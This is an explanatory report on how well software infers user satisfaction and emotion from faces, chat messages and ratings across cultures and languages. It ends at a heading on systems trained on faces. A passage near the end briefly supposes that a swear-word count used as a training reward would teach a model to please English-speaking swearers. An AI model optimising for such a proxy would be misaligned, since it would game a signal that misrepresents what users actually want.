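Suppose 80% of people who make a tight-lipped smile in country A are content and 20% are annoyed, while in country B the figures are reversed. A model trained on equal numbers from both countries can't use the smile to distinguish contentment from annoyance, so it will be right half the time. Training it on more faces from both countries won't change that. If the model is also given the country, it can be right 80% of the time.

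Singh and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they trained one model on all four groups, it scored 54.2%, lower than any of the separate models. Adding the person's group and a profile of that group's typical facial movements raised the score to 61.7%.

However, information about a person's group may have improved the model's guesses without making it better at reading faces, because neutral expressions made up 35% of the South Asian clips but only 14% of the East Asian ones. In a further test on the film clips, the researchers removed the group information by giving the model the same average profile for everyone. Its score still rose from 53.1% to 58.9%, compared with 63.9% when it used the correct group's profile, so more than half of the total improvement didn't depend on group information.

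The groups are based on appearance, which is a poor proxy for culture. Telling a general-purpose model someone's race is also risky because such models readily reproduced stereotypes about neutral faces. A company would do better to learn how each user's expressions relate to that user's own ratings.

Other attempts to make these systems more culturally diverse have had modest results. Dorn and colleagues tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini with extra training on folk tales, oral histories and community publications. GPT-4o-mini missed joy 4 times as often in African American Vernacular English as in general American English, and Latimer missed it 3.5 times as often. FaceReader's East Asian model still missed sadness in four in ten sad Taiwanese faces.

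### What accuracy leaves out

Most of these tests count software as correct when it agrees with people's labels. One such comparison used artificial faces, so there were no felt emotions to detect, although Intel describes it as showing how well models match "actual emotions". The software had learned what experts thought the faces expressed.

With real users, two programs can agree with labellers equally often but differ widely in accuracy. Suppose labellers judge whether each of 100 users is satisfied, and get 60 right. A program that agrees with them about 90 users could be right about as few as 50, if the labellers were right about the other 10, or as many as 70, if they were wrong about those 10. In either case, its developer could advertise 90% accuracy by treating the labellers' judgements as correct.

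Many tests also leave out the expressions that people find hardest to interpret. Li and colleagues compared emotions using only photographs on which at least 90% of raters agreed. Singh and colleagues dropped clips that their annotators disputed, and EmoNet's voice benchmark includes only recordings on which three experts agreed exactly. This makes for a cleaner test, but a user reading a chatbot's answer may have a much less obvious expression.

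Discarding examples that annotators disagree on could also hide a cultural gap in accuracy. If Hughson and colleagues had kept only clips with unanimous labels, they would probably have lost more of the Filipino clips than of the North American ones, and the software might have seemed to work almost equally well for both groups.

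## Text cues compared with users' own ratings of AI conversations

Chat logs seldom include users' ratings of the answers, so companies guess whether users are satisfied from their next message. "Perfect, thanks" looks like satisfaction, and "no, I said vegetarian" looks like a complaint. To find out how accurate these guesses are, researchers have to ask the users, and very few studies have done so in more than one language.

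### How software scores a chat

The simplest method is a list of words that count for or against the assistant, like the one that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, uses to detect frustration. Anyone can inspect such a list, but it ignores context. When one user quoted in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) replies "No, It needs to be near Seattle, WA", the "no" is a mild complaint, but a user who answers "no" to "Can I help with anything else?" is probably content. Developers also need a separate list for every language.

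A trained classifier finds its own cues in labelled messages. With enough examples, it can learn that "no" after an offer of help doesn't indicate dissatisfaction. But if the labellers treated every thank-you as satisfaction, the classifier will too.

The third method is to have a language model score conversations using a rubric. Microsoft's version is called SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics). Developers show a language model some labelled conversations and ask why each one seems to have gone well or badly. The model condenses these reasons into a rubric, then uses it to score new conversations. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) applied SPUR to 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They subtracted each conversation's dissatisfaction score from its satisfaction score to get an overall score.

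SPUR's predicted satisfaction scores fell when users knew more about a topic than the assistant's replies showed. It is plausible that these users were less satisfied, but the study can't confirm it because it relied on SPUR's predictions. Palta and colleagues also kept only English conversations and warn that many people use Copilot in other languages.

SPUR judges whole conversations, and *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* reports that SPUR did relatively poorly on single messages. The paper's own system writes out its cues in plain language, such as "User declines with 'No'" or "User requests additional information", so a company with customers in several countries could have local staff read the cues and point out any that don't apply.

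Most of the cues also appear when users are satisfied. People repeat a request when the answer was bad, but also when they want a second batch of the same thing. They rephrase a question because the assistant misunderstood it, or because the answer gave them a better idea of what to ask. They change the subject because they are frustrated, or because they have what they came for.

### Labels supplied by outsiders

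Some of the largest studies did not ask users how satisfied they were. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 378 conversations in which people asked chatbots for programming help. A DeepSeek model scored the replies from 1 to 5, and human reviewers checked the scores, agreeing with the model in more than 87% of cases. The reviewers took thanks in the user's next message as a sign of satisfaction, and words such as "don't", "no" and "not" as frequent signs of dissatisfaction.

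The reviewers and the model could still have made the same mistakes, especially by reading negation as dissatisfaction. A programmer who writes "do not use recursion" may just be giving an instruction. Zhang and colleagues also report that satisfaction falls as conversations get longer and users spend more of the conversation fixing bugs, but a programmer who fixes a stubborn bug after many attempts may be very satisfied.

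Bian, Su and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese dataset in which gratitude is automatically labelled as satisfaction. For *A Benchmark for Joint Dialogue Satisfaction, Emotion Recognition, and Emotion State Transition*, they used recorded calls between telecom customers and human representatives to create 90,000 simulated conversations. An outsourced team labelled the emotion in each of about 1.6 million customer messages. A script then converted gratitude into "satisfied", no emotion into "neutral", and worry, anger, insults, disappointment and anxiety into "dissatisfied". Two graduate students reviewed the results.

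The labellers found no emotion in 96.3% of the messages. The script converted only gratitude into satisfaction, so just 0.7% of messages counted as satisfied. A customer who says "OK, bye" once their broadband starts working again would count as neutral.

The best model scored 0.82 out of 1 at reproducing these satisfaction labels. This score is a poor guide to how the model would perform on ordinary calls, because the experiment used about 70% of the emotional messages but fewer than 1% of the unemotional ones. A model that misclassified 2% of all the unemotional messages as grateful would produce about 30,700 false reports of satisfaction, compared with 11,661 messages that the labellers considered grateful.

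### Labels supplied by users

Saito and colleagues compared users' messages with their own ratings of the conversations. The English data came from a 2024 dataset in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. The researchers labelled a message as dissatisfied if it directly followed one of these replies. Of the 824 messages from 107 conversations, 147 (17.8%) were labelled dissatisfied.

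They tested whether software could pick out the 147 dissatisfied messages. The software scores each message on how likely it is to be dissatisfied, and a company can flag as many of the top-scoring messages as it likes. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are dissatisfied, and recall is the share of dissatisfied messages that are flagged. Flagging more messages raises recall but usually lowers precision.

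The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over all levels of recall. Perfect software would get 100, and software that scored messages at random would get about 17.8, because 17.8% of the messages it flagged would be dissatisfied.

The best score from the user's words alone was 33.1, from a small language model trained on part of the data. This is clearly better than chance, but about two in three flagged messages would be false alarms, averaged over all levels of recall. GPT-5.1, no longer OpenAI's newest model, scored about 26 when given only a prompt and at most two examples.

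The user's reaction added little. The small model scored 32.0 when it was given only the assistant's reply. Scores varied by several points depending on how the researchers divided the data, so a gap of about one point is not meaningful. GPT-5.1 scored higher with the user's words alone (25.9) than with the assistant's reply alone (20.3), but only 19.9 with both. In one conversation, ChatGPT explained how to write a search function and the user answered with a line of code. GPT-5.1 wrongly classified the message as dissatisfied, perhaps because it looked like an abrupt change of subject.

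Some dissatisfied users complained so indirectly that their message can be understood only alongside the previous one. One person asked how to uninstall a program, received general advice and wrote "Isnt there other way to delete it". The question isn't rude or even negative, but the user had marked the advice as dissatisfying. Indirect complaints are therefore common enough among people writing in English that companies shouldn't expect them only from cultures known for them.

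Saito and colleagues tried to detect such cases with anomaly detection, which converts messages into numbers and flags unusual ones. One detector's score rose from 20.0 to 32.8 when it had the user's previous message as well as the current one. Detection improved most for short messages, averaging about 10 words, that differed in style from the user's earlier ones. However, the best method, the trained model, had already scored 33.1 using a single message, so adding the user's history only brought the detector roughly level with it.

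Repetition was a sign of dissatisfaction in some English conversations. One user asked ChatGPT for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, and then asked for "5 more". The user had marked the ten as dissatisfying. The anomaly detectors missed this because the two requests were so alike, though a trained classifier caught it. Most readers would probably have missed it too, and taken the second request as a sign of interest.

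All these results exclude conversations that ended right after a reply the user had marked as dissatisfying. For this reason, the researchers dropped 50 of the 157 English conversations they started with, almost a third. If dissatisfied users in one country tend to argue with a chatbot and those in another tend to close the window, a score based on text will miss more of the dissatisfaction in the second country, however well the software understands the language.

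### Polish, Spanish and Japanese

Saito and colleagues ran a smaller test in three other languages. The table gives the results for the detector that had gained so much from the previous message in English:

| Language | Messages | Chance | User's message alone | With user's previous message | Assistant's reply alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 824 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 32.8 | 26.2 |
| Polish | 152 | 13.2 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 32.8 |
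| Spanish | 29 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 30.6 | 34.5 |
| Japanese | 192 | 26.1 | 31.7 | 30.7 | 33.3 |

Including the previous message raised the score by nearly 13 points in English, but by only 5 in Spanish and almost nothing in Polish, and it slightly lowered the score in Japanese. When the researchers used a different method to convert the messages into numbers, including the previous message lowered the score in Spanish, Polish and Japanese. A company that developed its detector on English chats might therefore rely on a cue that doesn't work in other languages.

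Scores can be compared across languages only relative to chance, which depends on how many messages are labeled dissatisfied. The Japanese score of 31.7 is only 5.6 points above its chance level, although it is much higher than the English score of 20.0.

The samples are also very small. The Spanish sample has 29 messages from six conversations, and only six of those messages are dissatisfied, so a single user could change the result. The Polish sample has 20 dissatisfied messages and the Japanese sample has 50. Saito and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of language and culture from those of sample size. The larger share of dissatisfied messages in Japanese doesn't show that Japanese users are harder to please, because the researchers collected those conversations separately, from paid crowdworkers, and the mix of tasks may have differed.

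The individual examples are more informative than the scores. A Polish user asked ChatGPT to work out how many seats three parties would win, got an explanation of the voting method instead, and sent almost the same request again. The user had marked the explanation as dissatisfying, so the repeated request signaled dissatisfaction, as it does in English. A Japanese user looking for a television series on terrestrial TV got a list of streaming services and replied, "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television." A word list and a rule about repetition would both count this message as a complaint, because it opens with a correction and repeats the request, but the user hadn't marked ChatGPT's answer as dissatisfying.

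Saito and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may express dissatisfaction less explicitly, and cite research in which Japanese speakers disclosed less about themselves than English speakers did. The television example doesn't fit this explanation well, because the user openly corrected the assistant and apparently didn't mind the mistake. Perhaps the user was patient, or saw correcting a chatbot as a normal part of using one. The researchers acknowledge that individual differences could be responsible. The dataset also contains very similar messages that sometimes followed a dissatisfying reply and sometimes an acceptable one.

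### Ratings from Chinese users

A much larger set of users' own ratings comes from China. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,124 conversations that 146 people held with AI assistants about presents, trips, recipes and learning new skills. GPT-4o labeled features of the conversations, such as how polite the user was, and people who checked a sample by hand agreed with 99.5% of the politeness labels.

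Satisfaction is far harder to judge. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection to build PersTurnBench, a test of 6,474 replies that 90 users had rated from 1 to 5. It counts any rating below 4 as dissatisfied. The researchers measured how well software found the dissatisfied cases with F1, which combines precision and recall. An evaluator modelled on SPUR scored 0.30, and the best evaluator scored 0.37. Software would score 0.37 if it found 37% of the dissatisfied cases and 37% of the replies it flagged were in fact dissatisfied cases.

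The best evaluator used each person's ratings from other kinds of task, such as trips and presents, to predict their ratings of recipes. It compared the replies a user had rated 3 with those they had rated 4 and identified what seemed to make the difference. It then ranked the recipe replies and assigned scores in the same proportions as the user had. For example, if a user had given a 5 to one reply in ten, about one recipe reply in ten would get a 5.

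Predictions from a crude method that reused the person's earlier scores correlated at 0.33 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.36 for the best evaluator and 0.13 for the one modelled on SPUR. Knowing how a particular person rates things helped more than a general rubric. This is encouraging for companies worried about cultural differences, because software that learns one user's habits doesn't need a theory of how people in that user's country behave.

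The best evaluator on PersTurnBench, however, used the conversation so far, the current request and the assistant's reply, but not the user's next message, so the benchmark doesn't test thanks or complaints as signs of satisfaction. All the conversations are in Chinese, so it also can't show whether satisfaction is harder to predict in one country than in another.

### What a thank-you is worth

The clearest evidence that thanking varies between languages comes from conversations between people. For *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018) filmed everyday life in eight language communities on five continents and looked for moments when someone asked for something and got it. They counted any sign of appreciation, including "sweet", "good job" and a nod. People showed appreciation after only 51 of 928 fulfilled requests (5.5%).

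English speakers in the United Kingdom showed appreciation most often, after 14.5% of fulfilled requests, and Italian speakers did so nearly as often. Speakers of Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador with no conventional way to say "thank you", showed appreciation after none of their 96 fulfilled requests. The study's statistical model implies a rate of about 2% for Polish speakers.

If people thanked chatbots as often as they thank each other, a thousand fulfilled requests would produce 145 thank-yous in English and about 22 in Polish. A company that used thank-yous to measure satisfaction would conclude that its product was more than six times as good in Britain as in Poland. This is only an illustration, because Floyd and colleagues filmed relatives, friends and neighbours who expected to help one another. They found that silence after getting help is normal in every language they studied,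 so a missing thank-you is very weak evidence of dissatisfaction.

A translated list of thank-you words can also miss gratitude expressed in other ways. In Japan, people can use an apology to show gratitude, as *Why do we feel close to a person who expresses gratitude?* explains. The common word "sumimasen" can mean "sorry" or "thank you". A classifier that associates apologies with things going wrong could count a grateful user as dissatisfied.

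Politeness in general is just as hard to compare. Japanese has a system of polite language called keigo, which *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) describes as expressing respect for superiors and outsiders, humility about oneself and a formal attitude. Much of it is in the choice of verbs and their endings, so counting words like "please" would miss it. Keigo also reflects the relationship between the speakers, and an annoyed customer can complain in perfect keigo. A sudden switch to plain forms might be a better sign of annoyance, although taking the previous message into account didn't help detect dissatisfaction in the small Japanese sample.

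People interpret emoji differently, even though emoji seem to need no translation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in emoji comprehension*, asked 523 adults in the United Kingdom and China to match 24 emoji faces with six emotions. Culture, age and gender all affected the answers. Older people were less accurate with surprised, fearful, sad and angry emoji, though not with happy ones, so researchers could mistake a difference in users' ages for a difference in culture.

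People also use emoji at different rates. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of Twitter in the United Kingdom with Weibo in China, which found significantly fewer emoji on Weibo. So satisfied Chinese users might send a smiling emoji less often than satisfied British users. The experiment can't confirm this because its participants didn't send any emoji.

### Manners with machines

*Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents were 14.5% more polite and formal than messages to AI assistants, but that emotional intensity did not differ significantly. A classifier trained on conversations with human agents could therefore misclassify ordinary bluntness toward an AI as annoyance, and it might do so more often in languages where people are especially formal with strangers.

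Politeness also changes during a conversation. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), users seldom thanked the chatbot in their first message and typically thanked it in their last. Their use of "please" rose steeply after the first message and then fell. The researchers suggest that people first treat the chatbot like a search engine, then more like a person.

Conversation length could therefore distort comparisons between countries. If users in one country ask a single question and leave, while those in another chat for ten minutes, the second group will have more chances to say thank you, even if the help is equally good. The timing of a thank-you also makes it hard to tell what it refers to. A user who gets a good recipe, then a useless wine recommendation, and finally types "thanks, bye" may be grateful for the recipe, but software that scores each reply separately will count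 the thanks toward the wine recommendation.

Neither study shows whether the differences between languages also appear when people talk to an AI. British users might not thank a chatbot because it has no feelings to hurt, which would bring them closer to Polish users, or they might thank it out of habit. To find out, researchers could ask users in both countries to rate every reply, then count the thank-yous after replies rated good and after those rated bad. The count after bad replies matters because a thank-you can be a polite way to give up, as in "OK, thanks anyway".

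## Surveys of feeling, satisfaction and attitudes to AI across countries

Checking smiles and thank-yous against users' own ratings works across countries only if a given rating means the same thing everywhere, and often it doesn't. Someone in Osaka who gives an AI assistant 7 out of 10 may be more pleased with it than someone in Mumbai who gives it 9.

### How people use rating scales

A response style is a habit of answering rating scales in a certain way, whatever the question. An extreme style means choosing the ends of the scale, a middling style means staying near the centre, and an agreeing style means tending to say yes. In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Harzing (2017) describes her comparison of these habits in 26 countries. Japanese respondents agreed least and chose the middle of the scale most often. Southern Europeans and most Latin Americans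 agreed more than people in Northern and Western Europe. Research Live's *Lost in translation?* reports a study of 20,000 people in ten countries, in which Brazilians and Mexicans gave the most extreme answers and Japanese respondents again favoured the middle.

This imaginary example shows how an extreme response style changes an average rating. A hundred users in each of two countries have identical opinions of a recipe assistant and rate it from 1 to 5. Users in country A choose 1 or 5 unless they have no strong view, while users in country B use the whole scale.

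| Opinion | Users in each country | Rating in A | Rating in B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Excellent | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 50 | 5 | 4 |
| So-so | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Poor | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The average is 4.2 in A and 3.8 in B. If the company instead reports the share of users who gave a 5, the gap is much wider, at 70% compared with 20%.

The company can't fix this by subtracting 0.4 from A's average, because the extreme style lowers the average when the product is bad. If 10 users think the assistant is good, 20 think it is so-so, 50 think it is poor and 20 think it is terrible, A's average is 1.8 and B's is 2.2. A tendency to agree is easier to detect, because people who have it may agree both that the assistant helped them and that it wasted their time.

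### Satisfaction and recommendation scores

Customer satisfaction scores differ widely between countries. Qualtrics XM Institute (2023) surveyed 28,400 consumers in 26 countries and found that Indonesians were satisfied with 86% of their recent experiences and Japanese consumers with 55%. According to Customer Experience Dive, nearly 90% of customers in Uruguay rate their satisfaction 9 or 10 out of 10 in Ipsos surveys, compared with about 50% in Belgium. These figures can't show how much of the difference is due to response style, because Indonesian shops may really please their customers more than Japanese shops do.

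*Calibrating NPS Across 18 Countries* (Temkin and Quaadgras, 2021) came closer to holding opinion constant by asking 17,509 people how likely they would be, on a scale from 0 to 10, to recommend companies they liked and then companies they disliked. The Net Promoter Score (NPS) is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. The score for companies people liked ranged from 64 in India to −47 in Japan.

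Three of the 18 countries show why a single cut-off fails. The averages below come from the published percentages for each answer.

| Country | 9 or 10 for liked companies | 9 or 10 for disliked companies | Average for liked | Average for disliked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brazil | 64% | 7% | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| India | 71% | 40% | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Japan | 10% | 2% | 5.9 | 2.8 |

On average, Indians rated companies they disliked slightly higher than Japanese people rated companies they liked. A 9 or 10 is rare in Japan, but it is better evidence there than in India that someone likes a company. In Japan it is five times as common for liked companies as for disliked ones, while in India it is less than twice as common. The first two columns are in effect a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and interpreting a rating requires both, as interpreting a smile does.

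XM Institute recommends avoiding NPS in countries where liked and disliked companies score less than 80 points apart, which rules out India, Hong Kong, South Korea and Japan. In Japan, much of the problem is the cut-off for counting someone as a promoter. Average ratings of liked and disliked companies are further apart in Japan than in India, and a cut-off of 7 or more would include 43% of Japanese ratings of liked companies and 9% of those of disliked ones.

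Response style may not explain all of this. XM Institute points out that people recommend companies more often in some countries than in others. Also, a quarter of Indian respondents gave disliked companies a 10, so some may have missed the word "dislike".

Regional generalisations about scores are unreliable too. Moss (2026), in *When Difference Doesn't Mean Different*, analysed Ipsos customer surveys from 2020 to 2025 and found that some Asian countries scored among the highest and that not all Latin American countries scored high. Brazil was near the top of the 18-country study but among the lower countries in the Ipsos ranking for recommendations. Moss also found that the usual pattern of high-scoring and low-scoring countries held when people answered from their own experience, but not when they judged their society, for example whether the economy favours the rich.

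Moss's most important warning for anyone testing an affect signal is that combining data from different countries can inflate or deflate correlations. Suppose that 30 of 100 users in country A smile and everyone there rates the assistant 9, while 10 of 100 users in country B smile and everyone there rates it 6. Within each country, users who smile give the same rating as users who don't. But if a company combines the data, people who smiled have an average rating of 8.3 and people who didn't have an average of 7.3, so smiling seems to predict satisfaction. The company should therefore test the signal separately in each country.

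### Wanting to feel excited or calm

Even if ratings were comparable, satisfied users might not all want to feel the same way. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes actual affect (how people feel) from ideal affect (how they want to feel). She proposed that American culture leads people to value excitement by encouraging them to influence their surroundings, while East Asian cultures lead people to value calm by encouraging them to adjust to others.

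Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, analysed data on 31,034 people from 124 datasets. Participants rated how much they felt states such as "excited" and "calm", and how much they would ideally like to feel them. To reduce the effect of response styles, the researchers normalised each person's answers using that person's own mean and spread before comparing groups.

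European Americans valued excitement and similar states 0.32 standard deviations more than East Asians did. If both groups follow a bell curve, this modest difference means that a randomly chosen European American would value excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much excitement they actually felt.

Contrary to the theory, European Americans valued calm slightly more than East Asians did (by 0.15 standard deviations), so the familiar claim that Americans want excitement and East Asians want calm is right only about excitement. Tsai and colleagues found that European Americans' desire for calm grew over the two decades of data, but only by about 0.009 points a year on a five-point scale.

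Differences within East Asia were larger. South Koreans valued excitement 0.85 standard deviations more than Japanese people did, so an assistant excited enough to suit South Korean users could seem exhausting to Japanese users.

However, a metric that rewards visible enthusiasm can misjudge satisfaction everywhere. When people across the whole sample rated how much they would like to feel different emotions, "happy", "content" and "satisfied" averaged 4.23 out of 5, calm states 3.95 and excited states 3.54. Someone who asks an AI to explain a letter from the tax office probably wants to stop worrying about it. If the explanation works, the user may show only quiet relief, which a metric that counts broad smiles and exclamation marks would undervalue.

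The error would probably be larger where fewer people want excitement, but the meta-analysis can't show how much larger because it measured what people want to feel, and someone who wants calm may still laugh at a good answer. The weak match between English and Japanese arousal ratings in the BRAVE study suggests that arousal is also hard to compare between languages.

Ideal affect may influence labellers as well as users. In an experiment that Tsai describes for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, European Americans saw photographs of partners and chose how to divide money with them. They gave more to partners who looked excited than to those who looked calm. If American labellers also prefer excited faces, they could rate a calm user as less satisfied, although the experiment didn't test this.

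### What people want from AI

People also differ in the relationship they want with an AI. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) found that Chinese participants placed less importance than European Americans on controlling AI and more on feeling connected to it. African Americans were between the two groups on connection but similar to European Americans on control. People who want a connection may chat, joke and thank the AI more, which would raise a satisfaction score based on friendly messages even if the answers were no better.

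In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025. The share who had used a chatbot for emotional support was 59% in the United Kingdom, 49% in Spain, 31% in the United States, 29% in Italy, 25% in Germany, 21% in the Netherlands and 20% in France.

The samples differed in age, so these aren't reliable national rates. People aged 25 to 34 made up 45% of the British sample but only 12% of the French one, and they were much more likely than older people to use chatbots this way. Within that age group, 84% of the British respondents and 53% of the French ones were users. Age explains only part of the gap between the two countries.

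Users rated statements about chatbots from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average trust was 4.30 in the United Kingdom and 4.14 in the United States, but between 3.49 and 3.67 in the other five countries. The Netherlands was lowest on trust, perceived benefits and intention to use chatbots. The United Kingdom and the United States still stood out after the researchers adjusted for age, religion, social status and other characteristics. However, country accounted for only 4% to 6% of the remaining variation, so nationality is a weak predictor of an individual user's opinion.

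Amat-Lefort and colleagues acknowledge that response styles may have affected the results. A tendency to agree is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Spaniards and Italians trusted chatbots less than Britons did, although Southern Europeans agreed more readily than Northern and Western Europeans in Harzing's comparison. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that chatbots may work better in English, in which case part of the difference in trust is real.

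The reasons people gave for using chatbots also make affect signals harder to interpret. Of the users surveyed, 49% wanted help with stress or anxiety, and 18% wanted company when lonely. Someone who types "I can't stop crying" after a break-up is unhappy, but may be very satisfied with the chatbot's reply. If people in one country bring more of their troubles to a chatbot, software that counts sadness as dissatisfaction will score users there as less satisfied.

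The survey also asked users to share their most recent message seeking support. In the United Kingdom, 67% did, compared with 38% in Germany. Studies that rely on volunteered conversations may therefore represent users in some countries better than in others.

### Remedies and where they fail

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people that respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* used 30 of them to measure how often people chose extreme or neutral answers. Correcting for these habits changed how the countries ranked on conscientiousness.

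A vignette for an AI product might describe Ana, who asks for a vegetarian recipe, gets one with bacon and has to ask again. Kenji rates Ana's satisfaction 4 out of 10 and his own 6. Maria rates Ana's 8 and her own 7. Maria rates her own satisfaction higher than Kenji rates his, but she thinks she is less satisfied than Ana, while Kenji thinks he is more satisfied than Ana.

The method assumes that Kenji and Maria imagine Ana to be equally satisfied. If people in Maria's country don't mind asking twice, Maria may really believe that Ana is content, and the correction will make Maria seem less satisfied than she is. The method also assumes that people judge themselves by the standard they apply to Ana, which modest people may not do.

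A correction for response style may not transfer to other kinds of question. Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in response style changed with the wording and the type of scale. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* reports that which kinds of people agree most depends on the answer format. A company that measured response styles with a ten-point scale would need to check them again before correcting a five-star rating.

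Forced choice avoids rating scales by asking users to pick the better of two answers, so nobody can choose the middle or agree with everything. Harzing found that asking people to rank options eliminated extreme, middling, agreeing and disagreeing response styles, while switching from a five-point to a seven-point scale only reduced the first two. Moss similarly recommends that companies compare a brand's rank among its competitors in each country.

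However, a forced choice shows only which answer a user prefers. If 60% of users in both Brazil and Japan prefer a new version of an assistant, the Brazilians may like both versions while the Japanese dislike both. Ranks are limited in the same way, because a bank can rank first in a country where all the banks are bad. Forced choice is therefore useful for choosing between versions within a country, but it can't show which country's users are more satisfied.

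When a study has no competitors to compare, Moss suggests asking users whether the experience was better than, worse than or in line with their expectations, and using the answers to recalibrate the ratings. Moss acknowledges that this assumes expectations are the same everywhere. Users who expect little from a chatbot in their own language could say it exceeded their expectations and still find it poor.

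Companies can also check ratings against behaviour, such as whether users finish the task or come back. If users in two countries have similar satisfaction scores but complete their bookings at very different rates, the company has reason to doubt the scores. Return visits can be misleading, because an employee may return to a bad assistant that the employer pays for, and a user who got a good answer may have no reason to return. A completed booking is closer to what the user wanted than a return visit, although the user may have completed it even though the assistant was unhelpful.

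How well ratings predict behaviour can also depend on culture. *Understanding the link between net promoter score and e-WOM behaviour* compared the recommendation scores of 4,864 hotel guests with what they later posted online, and found that guests who gave higher scores posted more positive messages. In a second study, of people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Egypt, the scores predicted positive and negative recommendations more strongly in more collectivist cultures. A company checking its ratings against online reviews would therefore need to know how readily dissatisfied customers in each country complain in public.

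## Affect signals in products: metrics, training rewards and legal limits

Companies rarely publish how they measure satisfaction, and one of the simplest metrics in use became public by accident. Much of what outsiders know about affect signals in products comes from leaks, freedom-of-information requests and marketing.

### A count of swear words

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly released the source code of its coding assistant, Claude Code. The developer Alex Kim (2026) published the part that detects frustration, which searches users' messages for English swear words and complaints, such as "wtf", "so frustrating" and "this sucks".

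According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the software appears to log each match as a sign of negativity. Kim told the magazine that the log doesn't affect Claude's replies and is "just a product health metric", which would let Anthropic see whether frustration rises or falls between releases. He added that a word search costs almost nothing, whereas having a language model judge every message would be expensive.

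Reports differ on whether Anthropic has confirmed this. Scientific American received no reply from the company, but Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* quotes a public reply by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code. Cherny wrote that the count is one of the signals Anthropic uses to judge whether people are having a good experience, and that it appears on a dashboard. Tangermann also reports a developer's finding that Claude Code classifies the moods of Anthropic's own employees in more detail and changes its behavior in response, asking frustrated employees to share their transcripts.

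The published code doesn't catch every swear word, so the magazine's headline is an exaggeration. The code finds "shit" and "what the fuck" but misses "bullshit" and "fuck, it deleted my files". It would also wrongly count "holy shit, it works" and "that's an awful lot faster" as frustration.

In other languages the search misses far more. Nothing on the list matches the German "so ein Mist" or the Polish "kurwa". A few words still match, because "horrible" has the same spelling in French and Spanish, and people who write in other languages sometimes type "wtf". The count for those languages would therefore be low but not zero. In one respect this is worse than a zero, because people could take a low count as a sign that few users are unhappy, whereas a zero would make them suspect the software.

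Translating the list would create new errors. In Spain, "de puta madre" contains a word for a prostitute but means "fantastic". A French programmer may type "putain, ça marche" in delight when the code finally runs. A Japanese user who has given up may write "mō ii" ("that's enough"), which contains no swear word and can also mean that the user needs nothing more.

These gaps matter even if Anthropic never compares countries. Suppose users are frustrated in 5% of messages in every language, and the search catches 20% of the frustrated messages in English but only 1% of those in Polish. If 900 of every 1,000 messages are in English and 100 are in Polish, it flags about 9. If the product then becomes popular in Poland and the split changes to 600 and 400, it flags about 6. The chart falls by nearly a third, although nobody is any less frustrated. (These figures are imaginary.)

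A separate chart for each language would avoid this error. It would also suit the purpose Kim describes, because a search that always misses the same share of complaints can still detect a change between releases. But the search flags only one in 2,000 Polish messages, so the Polish chart would need a great many messages to show a change.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, told Scientific American that a signal collected for one purpose can move into other parts of a product. Counting swear words is a crude but tolerable way to notice a bad release. If the same count were used as a training reward, it would teach a model to please people who swear in English.

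### Cameras at the ticket barrier

Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, planned something similar with faces. Documents obtained by a campaign group describe trials of AI cameras at eight stations, including Euston and Waterloo in London (Big Brother Watch, *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts*, 2024). When a passenger crossed a "virtual tripwire" at the ticket barriers, a camera took a picture and sent it to Amazon's Rekognition software. According to TechSpot, the software could label faces as happy, sad or angry. Security Today quotes the documents as saying that "potentially the customer emotion metric could be used to measure satisfaction".

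The campaigners say that some of the cameras analysed passengers' emotions. *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers' emotions* (Lancefield, 2024) reports a spokesperson's denial. The company did use the software to record passengers' gender and age range, but has stopped. The documents show that Network Rail had considered measuring satisfaction this way and had the means to do it, but not that it had a satisfaction score.

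Such a score would have been a poor measure of what passengers think of the trains, because people at a ticket barrier are looking for their tickets, reading their phones or waving to whoever has come to meet them. Cultural differences would also distort comparisons between stations. In Girard and McDuff's research on advertisements, people in the United Kingdom smiled more than five times as much as people in Indonesia, so a station's score would depend partly on where its passengers came from.

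Sellers of emotion recognition make similar claims in market research. According to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, the company Zenus told Hilton Hotels that an event with puppies and ice cream had been more engaging than the open bar. The result is plausible, but it doesn't show that guests were satisfied with the hotel, because people smile at puppies regardless.

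### Systems trained on faces

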